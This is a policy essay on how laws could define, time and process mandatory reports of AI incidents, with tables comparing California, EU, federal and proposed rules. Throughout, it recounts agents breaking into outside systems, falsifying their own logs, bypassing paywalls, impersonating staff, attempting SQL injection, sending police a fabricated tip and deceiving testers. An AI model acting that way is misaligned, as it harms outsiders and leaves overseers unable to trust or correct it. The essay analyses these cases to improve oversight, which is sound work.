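The simplest reporting trigger a legislature could write is "unexpected behaviour". It would cover every incident of 2026, from the Hugging Face break-in to the false tip that a Claude model sent to Philadelphia police, along with a great deal that no regulator needs to hear about. Models constantly surprise their developers, and most of the surprises are harmless or even welcome, as when a coding agent fixes a bug in a way no engineer had considered.

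The duty would also depend on what the developer had expected. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses. A company that took this advice could argue that it had expected an escape. A repeat a month later would be even less surprising, though more worrying, because the first repair had evidently failed.

Some tests are designed to provoke bad behavior, so if their results had to be reported, the developers that tested most thoroughly would file the most reports and look the most dangerous.

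### Harm done or a boundary crossed

Wei and Heim write that a law can define an incident by listing types of event, or by setting a threshold based on outcomes, on how a system behaved or on which procedure someone broke. They say it is unclear which approach suits AI. The AI laws and bills mostly define incidents by harm, as in the EU, or by whether the system crossed a boundary someone had set for it, as in Moran's bill.

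Harm is easier to prove than a model's intentions, and serious harm is rare enough for officials to read every report closely.

If developers have to report only incidents that cause harm, what a regulator learns depends on luck. Suppose the same mistake by a developer lets an agent into a hospital's network twice. The first time, the agent copies a file and leaves. The second time, it happens to crash a machine that a patient depends on. The developer would have to report only the second incident.

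Criminal law does little to fill that gap. When a person breaks into a computer system, a police investigation may reveal the details. But the main US hacking statute requires proof that the attacker intentionally gained access without authorisation, and Fischer and Presta point out that there is no clearly responsible party when an AI system acts by itself. A duty to report the crossing itself may be the only legal route by which the government learns of it.

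A boundary trigger misses harm that happens inside the limits, such as a chatbot's fatal medical error. The definition should therefore cover any event that crosses a boundary or causes serious harm. Adding serious harm to a boundary trigger adds little burden because it produces few extra reports.

### How serious, and whose boundary?

A boundary trigger on its own would catch trivial events, such as an agent opening a folder it should have left alone. The federal definition of a control incident excludes these by requiring the agent's actions to be "significant".

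This filter misses small events that matter only in combination. One incomplete visa application in May looks like a glitch, but 20 by the end of August look like a fault in how Anthropic ran its tests. OpenAI's staff likewise saw agents using a message board weeks before anyone understood what it would lead to. A drafter could reduce the problem by treating repeated minor breaches of the same kind as one significant breach.

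The federal definition also requires the agent to have compromised a policy, control or security measure "imposed by the operator", but outsiders set limits too. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the events Anthropic disclosed in October included cases in which Claude models worked around restrictions to reach data that a site offered only for a fee. Because the site set those restrictions, these cases fit the federal definition only if Anthropic also had a rule, at least an implicit one, against getting past other people's barriers. Moran's bill handles this better because it covers attempts to gain unauthorised access to systems, whoever owns them.

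Relying on the operator's limits also rewards vague instructions. Anthropic had barred the model behind the police tip from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying anything or making destructive submissions, but Bot Mutiny reports that the instructions did not rule out submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Most people would say that inventing a witness statement for the police breaks an unwritten rule, but a company's lawyer could reply that the model had followed every rule it was given.

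The agencies partly anticipate this by counting "implicit" policies and by recommending instructions that clearly state an agent's task and its limits. A binding law could go further and count any deception of a public authority as a reportable incident, whatever the agent's instructions said.

### Agents acting alone, or people misusing them

The federal definition excludes actions that an operator or an attacker directed, and there are good reasons to treat those separately. Hoefer regards a jailbreak and an agent crossing a limit unprompted as very different events, even if they produce similar headlines. They also call for different responses because, as Wei and Heim explain, a company can patch a security hole, but a model's misbehaviour is probabilistic and harder to remove. Sharing details of a safety failure mostly helps other developers avoid it, whereas other attackers can exploit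 the details of a security hole.

But judging whether a model acted without instruction is harder than it sounds. Claude models broke into three companies' systems after Anthropic had told the models that they were in a closed simulation with no internet access, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing*. A configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they mistook the companies' systems for targets in a "capture-the-flag" exercise, a hacking contest in which players break into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

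Anthropic had directed the models to hack, but not to hack those companies. On a narrow reading of the definition, the break-ins were instructed and therefore fall outside it. NIST, NSA and CISA seem to intend a broader reading, since their examples of control incidents include an agent exploiting a misconfiguration introduced by human error. The broader reading makes more sense, because otherwise an incident could fall outside the definition just because the developer made a mistake in its own setup.

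Including all misuse would produce too many reports. People use chatbots for petty fraud every day, and a regulator has no use for a report on each attempt. The workshop report that NIST published in November still discusses attacks on AI systems and harms from misuse alongside malfunctions and unintended actions. One reasonable compromise is to require a report on misuse only when it causes serious harm or reveals a dangerous new capability. Moran's bill covers misuse that reveals such a capability.

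The cause of an incident could also go in a later report. Wei and Heim suggest that for severe incidents a law might require a prompt first notice and let the company amend it as the investigation proceeds. The company could then report that an agent had attacked a server before determining whether the agent was following hidden commands.

### Near misses

GovAI wants mandatory reporting to include near misses. It points out that several places already had reporting requirements in 2026, yet the public learned of the incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved. Even limited, voluntary investigations of some of these incidents produced specific lessons for building safer systems. GovAI argues that without a wider reporting duty, a future incident could expose an important failure that no developer has to report or explain to its competitors.

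Hoefer adds that repeated close calls can reveal which safeguards keep nearly failing. A collection of reports could also show which behaviours look alarming in tests but rarely lead to harm, so regulators would know what they can stop worrying about. Supporters of reporting seldom mention this benefit.

The main difficulty is that whether an event counts as a near miss depends on what would otherwise have happened, and people can reasonably disagree about that. Moran's near-miss category, for instance, includes cases in which only a user's lack of "capability or intent" prevented serious harm, so a developer would have to report it if a chatbot gave complete instructions for a chemical weapon to a curious student with no laboratory.

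The near-miss category in Moran's bill adds less than it appears to, because the bill already counts attempts as incidents. If an agent tries to get around its safeguards and the sandbox contains it, the attempt is still reportable.

A near-miss category would add more to a harm-based law, but perhaps not enough. Suppose California required reports of events that nearly met its current thresholds. The Hugging Face attack might not count as a near miss, because it injured nobody, did not come close to causing $1 billion in damage and, as far as anyone has shown, did not come close to injuring anyone. To cover the attack, which GovAI uses to illustrate the problem, California would also have to broaden its definition of an incident.

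### Testing and internal use

A duty limited to systems in customer use would have covered none of the seven main incidents of 2026, which all arose in training or testing. Ortega proposed such a duty in 2025. The idea has some logic, since released products expose far more people to risk and developers are supposed to find failures during testing. A company that had to report every bad test result to a regulator might run fewer or easier tests.

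Governments can also learn about internal models when developers share information voluntarily. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, distinguishes this from incident reporting, which it describes as a formal notification. A developer might voluntarily brief officials on a new capability or on early results from red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* suggests a more structured approach, in which a developer would write a report whenever it started using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, arguing that this use was safe.

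Both ideas are useful, but neither replaces an incident report. A developer can skip a voluntary briefing, and is most likely to do so when the news is embarrassing. A risk report describes what the developer expects before it starts using the model, so OpenAI's could not have described the message board its agents later improvised.

GovAI therefore recommends that mandates include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic reacted by turning off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. This supports GovAI's recommendation, because it suggests Anthropic thought problems in testing could have effects outside the test.

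Once a law covers tests, it needs an exemption for the ones that provoke misbehaviour on purpose. The episode involving Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI shows how one could go wrong. Neely (2026) recounts in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* that Trajectory gave agents an impossible task and told them never to stop or give up. The agents searched Epoch AI's live website for answers that did not exist. They attempted an SQL injection, an attack that slips database commands into a website's input, and posed as named members of Epoch's staff. Trajectory then pointed them to a local copy of the site, but they twice worked out that it was a copy and went back to the real one.

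Epoch AI has since proposed that evaluators obtain informed consent before testing, and a legislature could apply the same principle by ending the exemption as soon as an agent reaches a system whose owner has not agreed to the test. The attack on Epoch AI would then fall outside the exemption because it reached a real website without the owner's consent, even if a developer argued that the instructions provoked everything the agent did. Lies that a team deliberately provoked inside its own laboratory would stay exempt.

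Moran's exemption has a different safeguard, which is that it does not apply if the behaviour indicates what the model would do in deployment. This is sensible in principle but hard to judge, particularly when agents can tell a test environment from a real one. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere, or it may misbehave because it thinks nothing is at stake.

### Developers only, or everyone who runs an agent?

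Most of the laws and bills put the duty on developers and use computing power to decide which developers are covered. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that this approach cannot account for agents. They wrote the paper for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University in response to New York's law, and they propose criteria based on how autonomously a system acts, where it runs and what tools it can use. A model that poses little danger when helping with homework poses much more when it has the password to a company's bank account.

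Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are a second problem because the developer cannot see what they do on other people's computers. Matias and Zhang note that in June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running locally could power a worm, a malicious program that spreads by itself, and that the worm could adapt its strategy from one device to the next. If someone released such a worm, the model's developer would have no logs to check and probably nothing to report. Matias and Zhang want reporting duties to extend to every company involved in supplying and running an AI system.

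They also say that chain is growing quickly. By early 2026 developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents. Meta released Muse, a system for agents, in September, and it soon passed four million users.

Those numbers are also the best argument against a broad duty. A bakery that uses an agent to order flour cannot tell whether a strange order was an ordinary mistake, an attack or a control incident. If both the bakery and its software supplier had to report, the regulator would receive two reports of the same event, and the bakery's would contain little useful information. Matias and Zhang recognise the burden of reporting and call for infrastructure that would reduce it.

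Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which 81% of consumers who reported a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. If people behave the same way with AI, the company that provides an agent service will hear about most failures first. A law could make that company responsible for reporting, so that a customer such as a bakery would only have to complain to its supplier. Businesses that run powerful agents on their own servers would have to report for themselves.

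None of this works unless someone knows whose agent it was. Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems several days before either company connected it to OpenAI. GovAI recommends requiring more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to whoever is responsible for it. This would help victims warn the right company and help regulators notice when a company had failed to report. Tracing will be hardest for open models, since whoever runs one can remove any identifying features the developer built in.

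Better attribution could improve behaviour even without a mandate. Neely thinks Trajectory behaved better because Epoch AI was certain to publish its own account. This is plausible, but such pressure works only when the victim has noticed the attack and can identify the attacker. Neely concedes that two voluntary reports are a thin basis for a general conclusion.

### What the developer knew, or should have known

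If a duty applies only to incidents that a developer knows about, the developer has a reason not to look. Extending the duty to incidents it should have known about removes that reason. In its own account, as Neely describes it, Trajectory admits a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave. That gap would help excuse the firm under a test of actual knowledge but count against it under the broader test. The broader test's result seems right, because any company can arrange cover for an absent manager.

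The broader test could put companies at a disadvantage for keeping thorough records. A company that records everything its agents do will have stored some early sign of almost any incident, and a prosecutor could later argue that the company should have understood it. If the company had kept few records, there would be nothing to find. GovAI's recommendation that the rules specify which data developers must preserve would help, because poor record-keeping would then be a violation in itself.

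A developer with good records might search them carefully and still miss an incident. Matias and Zhang warn that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding outputs that score well, gives those models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that science has no reliable way to minimise the problem. A fair rule would therefore require developers to monitor their agents as a careful company would, but would not punish them merely for missing an incident.

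### Six events under four definitions

The table applies the definitions to three real events and three hypothetical ones. The deceptive model hides a mistake from its developer during an ordinary coding test. In the jailbreak, a user tricks a public chatbot into giving advice on building a biological weapon, but nobody follows the advice. The chatbot error is a wrong answer about a shop's opening hours.

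The answers assume that each law covers the model and its developer. California's column also roughly applies to New York and Illinois, because Fischer and Presta say all three states use essentially the same definition. A "yes" in the federal column doesn't mean that reporting is legally required, because the federal guidance is voluntary.

| Event | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act | Moran's bill | Federal control incident |
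|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Unclear. The state said no, but the agents' falsified records might count as deceiving the developer | Unclear. Lawyers disagree about whether a hack of this kind is serious harm and whether the research exemption applies | Yes. The agents gained access they had no permission for | Yes. Nobody told them to attack an outside company |
| Visa applications | No. No injury, and the model did not deceive Anthropic | No. None of the listed harms followed | Unclear. The model left its practice copy, but anyone may open the real form | Yes, if 20 forms are "significant". The model went outside its task |
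| False police tip | No. The model deceived the police, not its developer | No. The police did not act on it | No. The model evaded no oversight and gained no special access | Unclear. Its instructions allowed forms, but lying to police may break an implicit rule |
| Model deceives its tester | Unclear. The lie must materially increase catastrophic risk | No. Nobody suffered harm | Yes. The bill names deception of evaluators | Unclear. The lie weakens oversight but may not be "significant" |
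| User's jailbreak | No. No catastrophe followed | No. No harm followed | Unclear. Reportable if the advice would give real help to someone who could not otherwise build the weapon | No. An attacker directed the action |
| Ordinary chatbot error | No | No | No | No |

Neither of the two laws in force clearly covers any of the six cases. Moran's bill and the federal definition each clearly cover two, but the Hugging Face case is the only one they share. The bill applies when a model shows signs of resisting control, so it covers the lie to the tester. The federal definition applies when an agent leaves the task its operator set. That includes the visa applications, even though the model showed no sign of resisting anyone.

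None of the definitions clearly covers the police tip. According to Bot Mutiny, the police department treated the tip as spam and did not pass it on for investigation. Anthropic could not have relied on the department's spam filter, and a more convincing tip might have reached a detective, so the outcome may not justify leaving the event out. A near-miss category seems most useful for events like this, provided that it covers harm to outsiders and not just loss of control.

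If the tester had designed the coding test to make the model lie, California's law would exclude the lie, and Moran's bill might too. The federal definition has no such exemption, so the lie would still count if it was significant.

### How the threshold changes the number of reports

The following calculation uses invented rates to show the effect of scale. It assumes that one developer runs five million agent tasks a day.

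| Trigger | Assumed rate | Reports a day | Reports a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any unexpected behaviour | 1 in 100 tasks | 50,000 | 18.25 million |
| Any uninstructed breach of a limit | 1 in 10,000 | 500 | 182,500 |
| A significant uninstructed breach | 1 in 1 million | 5 | 1,825 |
| A breach that reaches an outsider's system | 1 in 50 million | 0.1 | About 37 |
| Serious harm to a person | 1 in 5 billion | 0.001 | About 1 every 3 years |

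If an official spends an hour on each report and works 1,600 hours a year, the first trigger would require more than 11,000 officials for this one developer, the second 114, and the third just over one. The word "significant", which has no agreed scale, therefore accounts for a hundredfold difference in the regulator's workload.

Near misses need not overwhelm the reporting system if the law covers only those that could have caused serious harm. Wei and Heim cite an upper estimate from medicine of 300 near misses for every harmful event. At that ratio, the last row would produce about 110 reports a year. The ratio for AI may be very different, but a regulator could handle several times as many reports.

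The law must also specify what counts as one report. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI might have had to file hundreds of nearly identical reports under a rule that counted each task separately, but a rule that grouped connected events would have required only one. Moran's bill leaves such details to the Commerce Department. The U.S. House of Representatives text directs the department to minimise duplication and undue burden.

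A regulator can also ask developers to report each significant breach individually but send only periodic totals for minor ones. Officials could then see whether minor breaches were becoming more common without reading 182,500 reports. Ziosi and coauthors count the triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

A high reporting threshold does much less to reduce the developer's own work. A monitor that wrongly flagged one task in 1,000 would raise 5,000 false alarms a day if the developer ran five million daily tasks. If those tasks also included five significant breaches, the developer would have to sort through about 1,000 false alarms for each breach, however few reports it sent. After a serious incident, investigators would often find an alert that somebody had dismissed. A "should have known" standard would therefore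 have to depend on whether the company had a reasonable system for deciding which alerts to investigate. If the existence of an alert were enough, nearly every developer would be in violation.

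## What goes into a report, and what happens to it?

A developer that intends to comply with a law that covers an escaped agent still has to work out when the report is due and what belongs in it, often while its engineers are trying to find out what the agent did. Somebody in government then has to read the report and decide whether to act on it.

### When the clock starts

A reporting deadline can run from the day an incident happened, the day the developer detected it, or the day the developer had good reason to believe it was reportable. Hoefer points out that the false police tip involved at least three different clocks. Anthropic took about ten weeks to notice the tip, so a 15-day limit running from the event would have expired about eight weeks before the company knew it had anything to report.

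A deadline that runs from the event penalizes companies that are slow to detect incidents. A legislature may want that, but a company that found an old incident in its logs would already have missed the deadline, which gives it a reason to keep quiet. If the deadline runs from detection, a company can delay it by monitoring less closely. The FRONTIER Act's "reasonable belief" standard is a compromise, though lawyers can still argue about which facts were enough to establish that belief.

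However the law sets the filing deadline, it could require the report to state when the event happened, when the first alert went off and when somebody understood it. A regulator would then see a ten-week delay in detection even if the company had filed on time.

### A first notice, then a fuller report

Deadlines in the AI laws and bills range from one hour, for emergencies, to 15 days. A short deadline makes sense while a victim can still use the news to cancel stolen passwords or check its servers, but it rarely leaves enough time to find the cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of an OpenAI update in April 2025 that made a model excessively flattering. The cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which eventually suggested that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem in combination.

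In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's first public statement also left out important facts, and the full account came 36 days later. A mandatory report filed on the day of the first statement would probably have had similar gaps.

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a May 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns against deadlines that assume a company has already found the root cause. It argues that such deadlines either produce premature and unreliable reports or place unrealistic burdens on companies. The warning is sound, but a legislature can still keep the deadline short if it requires less information in the first report.

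According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, signatories to the EU's Code of Practice file a first report within two to 15 days, depending on the incident's severity. They send updates every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Suppose OpenAI's duty had begun on 20 July with the five-day limit, and the incident had counted as resolved when OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. The first report would have been due on 25 July, an update around 22 August and the final report by 25 October. A company could delay the final report by keeping the incident open, but it would still have to send updates.

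A first notice could fit on one page and cover what the agent seems to have done, which outside systems it reached, whether it is still active, and whom officials should call. The company should be able to correct these details later without penalty, unless it deliberately misled the regulator.

### What CSET would put in the report

Dixon and Frase drew up a template for mandatory reports in *AI Incidents* (2025). They compared 12 databases and documents on AI harms, then looked at what transport, healthcare and cybersecurity regulators collect. The right-hand column below shows how OpenAI might have filled in the template for the Hugging Face attack.

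| Component | What the template asks for | Possible entry for Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Type of event | Incident or near miss | Incident |
| Type of harm | Physical, environmental, economic, reputational, public interest, rights or psychological | Economic, which includes harm to property |
| Mechanism of harm | Technical factors; other factors such as weak governance or misuse | Flaws in shared infrastructure; staff saw early warnings and let the tests continue |
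| Severity | Whether the harm is reparable, how acute it was, who suffered it, how many people were exposed, how long it lasted, how often it recurred and whether they could opt out | Hugging Face could replace credentials but could not get back copied code; the main intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July |
| Technical information | System card, model card and datasheet, which describe the system, the model and its training data | Documents for GPT-5.6 Sol and for an unreleased research prototype |
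| Context | Purpose, sector, dates, location, reporter, existing safeguards | A hacking test with reduced safeguards, meant to run offline |
| People and organisations | Those who built and ran the system, and those it affected | OpenAI; Hugging Face and the owners of accounts on four other services |
| Response | What the company did to limit or end the incident | Work with Hugging Face to trace the attack; a planned protocol for escalating such behaviour |
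| Ethical impact | An assessment using UNESCO's tool or the OECD's principles | Probably little that the other entries leave out |

The template suits some AI failures better than others. In one of Dixon and Frase's examples, a facial recognition system wrongly marks shoppers as likely thieves, so it matters how many people the system scanned and whether they could object. Those details are much less useful for understanding a break-in. The template has fields for an incident's start and end dates but not for its discovery date, so a regulator could not tell from the completed form how long the developer took to notice the incident.

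It also asks for documents describing the model, but not for a step-by-step account of what the model did. Signatories to the EU's code, by contrast, must include in their reports a timeline, the chain of events, the model's part in them and a root-cause analysis, according to the Future of Life Institute.

### The evidence a developer must have kept

A company can write that account only if it kept the records. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into the system's design, the circumstances it met and errors in how the agent handled its task, such as overlooking an input or misjudging what it meant. An investigator needs different evidence for each:

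- **Agent logs.** These should record everything the agent received and did, including web pages it read, its written reasoning and its actions, with timestamps.
- **The model version.** Investigators need the exact version and settings to rerun the incident, and a list of recent changes to see whether an update caused it.
- **Instructions.** Nobody could tell from the police tip alone that Anthropic's instructions had not ruled out submitting forms.
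- **Tools and safeguards.** In the visa case, a log of tool errors would show that the practice form had failed to load, and a record of the safeguards in place would show why nothing stopped the model from using the real one.

Many companies that run agents don't have these records. Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS (2026), told an audience at NIST that its customers lack prompt logs, model version histories and records of agents' decisions. It warned that such evidence "does not exist" if it isn't collected before the incident.

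Developers keep more, though not always for long. In 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies, according to Ezell and colleagues. Anthropic and OpenAI also let some approved customers opt for no storage. The developers in the Medicare and police-tip cases took more than seven weeks to notice what their agents had done. Both agents were running internally, where a developer may well keep records longer. But if a customer's agent had sent the police tip, its logs could have been deleted before anyone checked them.

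Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending it if an investigation is needed. They would also allow longer storage for risky uses, such as agents that can spend money. An extension helps only if somebody notices the incident before the initial period ends, so that period should be longer than developers usually take to detect incidents. Complete logs take up storage, and they can contain private information such as a user's emails or medical questions. To protect privacy, Ezell and colleagues suggest putting a redacted log in the report and giving investigators the complete one on request.

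GovAI wants the rules to specify what frontier developers must preserve, rather than leave the choice to each company. A similar proposal in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to preserve forensic records as well as report incidents, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

Preserved logs can still mislead. OpenAI's agents falsified small parts of their own records, and Ezell and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its output. Hoefer reports that the federal guidance of October calls for tamper-resistant logs, which should mean storing them where the agent cannot write. Johnson reports that Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models under test because there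 is too much data for people to read. A report may therefore depend on one model's summary of what another model did, and any such reliance should be disclosed in the report.

### Who may read it

OpenAI's on-call staff responded to an alert on 27 June and advised that there was no need to stop the run. This may be the most useful detail of the Hugging Face case for other developers, but it is also the one a plaintiff's lawyer would most want to use in court. Hoefer explains that a candid report sets out what failed, what the engineers knew and when they knew it, all of which a prosecutor or regulator could use against the company. An attacker could also use a report that described a flaw other developers had not yet fixed.

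A safe harbour is the usual answer to the legal risk. Moran's bill would keep a report from being used against the company that filed it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a different kind, in which a company can receive a reduced penalty or immunity if it finds a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it.

Critics can fairly object that protecting companies that report incidents shields negligence, because a careless company could escape punishment by owning up quickly. Supporters reply that the protection can have conditions. The version in *Frontier AI Auditing* excludes certain serious or bad-faith cases, and Kolt and colleagues would combine a safe harbour with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. Immunity from penalties is still a large concession, and much depends on how strictly the law defines those exclusions. Keeping the report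 out of court is a smaller concession, since a victim or prosecutor can prove the same facts from server logs and witnesses. That makes it the better starting point, although it is hard on a victim whose only good evidence is the company's report. GovAI recommends pilot schemes, which seems right while nobody knows how much more AI developers would disclose in return for protection.

Confidentiality also raises the worry that people harmed by an agent will never find out. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the federal guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. But NIST, NSA and CISA do ask companies to coordinate with affected parties, so a report can stay confidential while the victim hears directly from the developer. A statute could require developers to notify victims and tell them what they need to know to protect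 themselves. In the Medicare case, the victim needed to know which server to check, and the developer could have explained later why the agent had gone there.

The public usually gets an anonymised summary at most. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) suggests matching the level of detail to the purpose, with separate versions for public release, reproducing an incident and court cases. Its standard report would avoid narrative and use categories broad enough for each to contain a sufficient number of reports. But there are so few frontier developers that readers could identify OpenAI from a summary recording one loss-of-control incident in July 2026, and other developers would learn little from a vaguer summary.

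The public summary can show how many reports arrived and whether certain failures are becoming more common, and the regulator can send the technical details to other developers in a restricted bulletin. Some loss of anonymity may also be worth accepting. *Beyond Predictable Paths* notes that fear of exposing intellectual property leads to under-reporting, but a regulator can remove trade secrets from a report and still name the company.

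### What happens after filing

| Design | What follows a report | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Filing only | Officials read it and may pass it on | Nobody outside the company checks its account |
| Independent investigation | Outsiders examine logs and question staff | It is slow and needs legal power to demand evidence |
| Required fixes | The company submits a repair plan and somebody verifies the work | An inexpert regulator may accept a superficial repair |
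| Shared lessons | Other developers learn what failed | Details may help attackers or reveal trade secrets |

California's system does little more than file the reports it receives. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes a checklist for judging reporting systems, and one item is whether officials have published records of receiving or handling specific AI incidents. California would fail that test because, although it has an official channel and a legal duty to report, it does not publish even the number of reports. A government that wants to do more has to pay for it. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues point out in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, when Anthropic could raise $4 billion from a single investor. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, adds that a government that can receive reports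 may still be unable to act on them.

Dixon and Frase want an independent agency modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States. The agency would look for facts that nobody knew when the report was filed, such as which safeguards had failed and whether the same thing had happened before unnoticed. The idea gained support after the summer. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reported in September that experts were calling for a new federal investigative agency. In November, members of both parties proposed a review board for cyber and AI incidents, according to DiMolfetta's *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (2026).

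For now, developers choose their own investigators. Johnson reports criticism that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few little-known research organisations, including METR and Redwood Research, when established incident-response firms could do the work. An ordinary security firm might be better at tracing stolen credentials, but it would have less experience working out why 700 agents joined an attack. The more serious problem is that the company sets the terms of the investigation. OpenAI decided which weeks METR could examine, and GovAI says the limited scope of the voluntary investigations left important questions unanswered.

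No agency could investigate every incident. Johnson writes that many researchers at the frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer. GovAI would require independent investigations only of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. For the rest, a regulator could read the company's own analysis and investigate a sample.

An investigation also achieves little if the company does not fix the problems it uncovers. OpenAI rebuilt its compromised internal service and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July, four days before the main attack on Hugging Face began. GovAI would require developers to write a plan to fix each failure and have someone check that they carried it out. Under the federal guidance, companies should verify and strengthen containment before they restart their agents. Johnson reports that, under the guidance, senior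 executives should also take part in the decision to restart, and only once they know the risks. If this rule had been binding, OpenAI's leaders might have learned about the message board before the tests resumed.

### What the companies already share

GovAI's last recommendation is to spread the lessons across the industry. The largest Western developers already have a private arrangement for this. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to exchange safety information, and Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have tested it. The Forum built legal and technical systems to protect intellectual property and comply with competition law.

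The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks and other ways past their safeguards
- threats from people trying to gain access to models or manipulate them
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as skill at hacking or at acting autonomously

Recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards, planning for incidents and designing tests. A company may not use a rival's disclosure to build a better product.

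The three categories fit the incidents of 2026 poorly because they mostly cover what people might do to a model or with it. OpenAI could have reported its agents' hacking skill as a dangerous capability, but the visa applications do not clearly belong in any category. Every developer that tests agents on copies of real websites would benefit from hearing about the visa applications.

The Frontier Model Forum says the first year led to concrete safety improvements at member firms, but it gives no examples. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear exactly how members used the agreement, and saw no public evidence that xAI, which is not one of the six, systematically shares such information with other companies. The Forum wants to bring in more developers and explore sharing with governments.

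The Forum accepts some mandatory reporting to government but wants the duty to be narrow. It asks for reportable incidents to be defined by concrete thresholds or categories of harm, with input from the companies that must file. It argues that near misses and other early warnings should generally be reported voluntarily, because too many minor reports would hide the serious ones.

The Forum's members would have to file these reports, so they have an interest in a narrow duty, but independent researchers have reached a similar position. Gailmard and colleagues, at Stanford University, recommend starting with mandatory reports of narrowly defined, severe events and leaving lesser harms to voluntary reporting. They argue that broad or ambiguous duties can discourage participation or produce poor data. Dixon and Frase would go further and require reports of near misses as well as incidents, since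 a near miss differs from an incident only in its outcome. They would leave only hazards to voluntary reporting.

The disagreement is about whether companies will volunteer embarrassing news. OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet in May, but the company didn't describe this publicly until August. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI told the Forum's other members any sooner. Even if it did, no government would have heard through that channel, and neither would Hugging Face, which was not part of the pilot.

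The Forum is more convincing when it warns that companies will share less information with one another if doing so exposes them to reporting requirements. A legislature can avoid this by attaching the duty to the event, so that a company must report a serious escape whether or not it has discussed it with rivals, and the discussion itself creates no duty to report.

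## Have reporting duties worked in other industries?

Mandatory reporting usually gets regulators more reports, but whether it makes an industry safer is much less clear. The best evidence of a benefit comes from data-breach laws, while a 2001 review of hospital reporting found no study showing that it had improved patient safety. Aviation and nuclear power have strong safety records and long-established reporting systems, but they also improved their equipment and training over the same decades, so we can't tell from their records how much reporting contributed.

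### Aviation

US aircraft operators must report significant accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates the causes but cannot force anyone to follow its recommendations. Airlines must also report certain accidents and collisions to the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A crash is hard to hide, so few are likely to go unreported. Reporting rates can be high for smaller events too. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the FAA. Most of those reports come through one central system, and the rest come through at least ten others.

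Near misses mostly go to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential scheme run by NASA. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics report voluntarily. NASA removes their names, and with some exceptions the FAA cannot use the reports to punish anyone. *Reporting and preventing medical mishaps* (Barach and Small, 2000), a review of reporting systems outside medicine, notes that people who report within ten days of the event can also get limited immunity for non-criminal offences. The scheme has received more than two million reports since 1975. Nobody knows what share of all near misses that represents, because there is no count of the unreported ones.

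Barach and Small write that near-miss data helped to redesign aircraft, airports, air traffic control and pilot training. That is good evidence that the industry learned from the reports. They are more cautious about accidents, saying only that reporting systems are "thought to have contributed importantly to low accident rates". This expert judgement does not separate the effect of reporting from that of better engines or navigation.

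The scheme has also been hard to copy. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar one for trains, again run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 US railroads joined. Wei and Heim report that some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear operators must report many kinds of events to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, some of them immediately. The rules that Wei and Heim list cover radiation exposures above legal limits, breaches of physical security and attempted thefts of nuclear material. An attempted theft may not harm anyone, so in this respect the nuclear rules are closer to Moran's bill than to California's SB 53.

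The nuclear power industry also has a system for reporting near misses without penalty. Barach and Small trace its acceptance to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, after which operators feared that another disaster at any plant would damage them all. That fear outweighed their objections to reporting.

Barach and Small say that the nuclear industry's closer attention to safety also led to fewer outages and shutdowns. This result is more concrete than any they give for aviation, but reporting was only one part of the change, and a plant with fewer shutdowns is not necessarily less likely to have a serious accident. They give no count of the nuclear reports and no estimate of how many events operators failed to report.

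### Hospitals and medical devices

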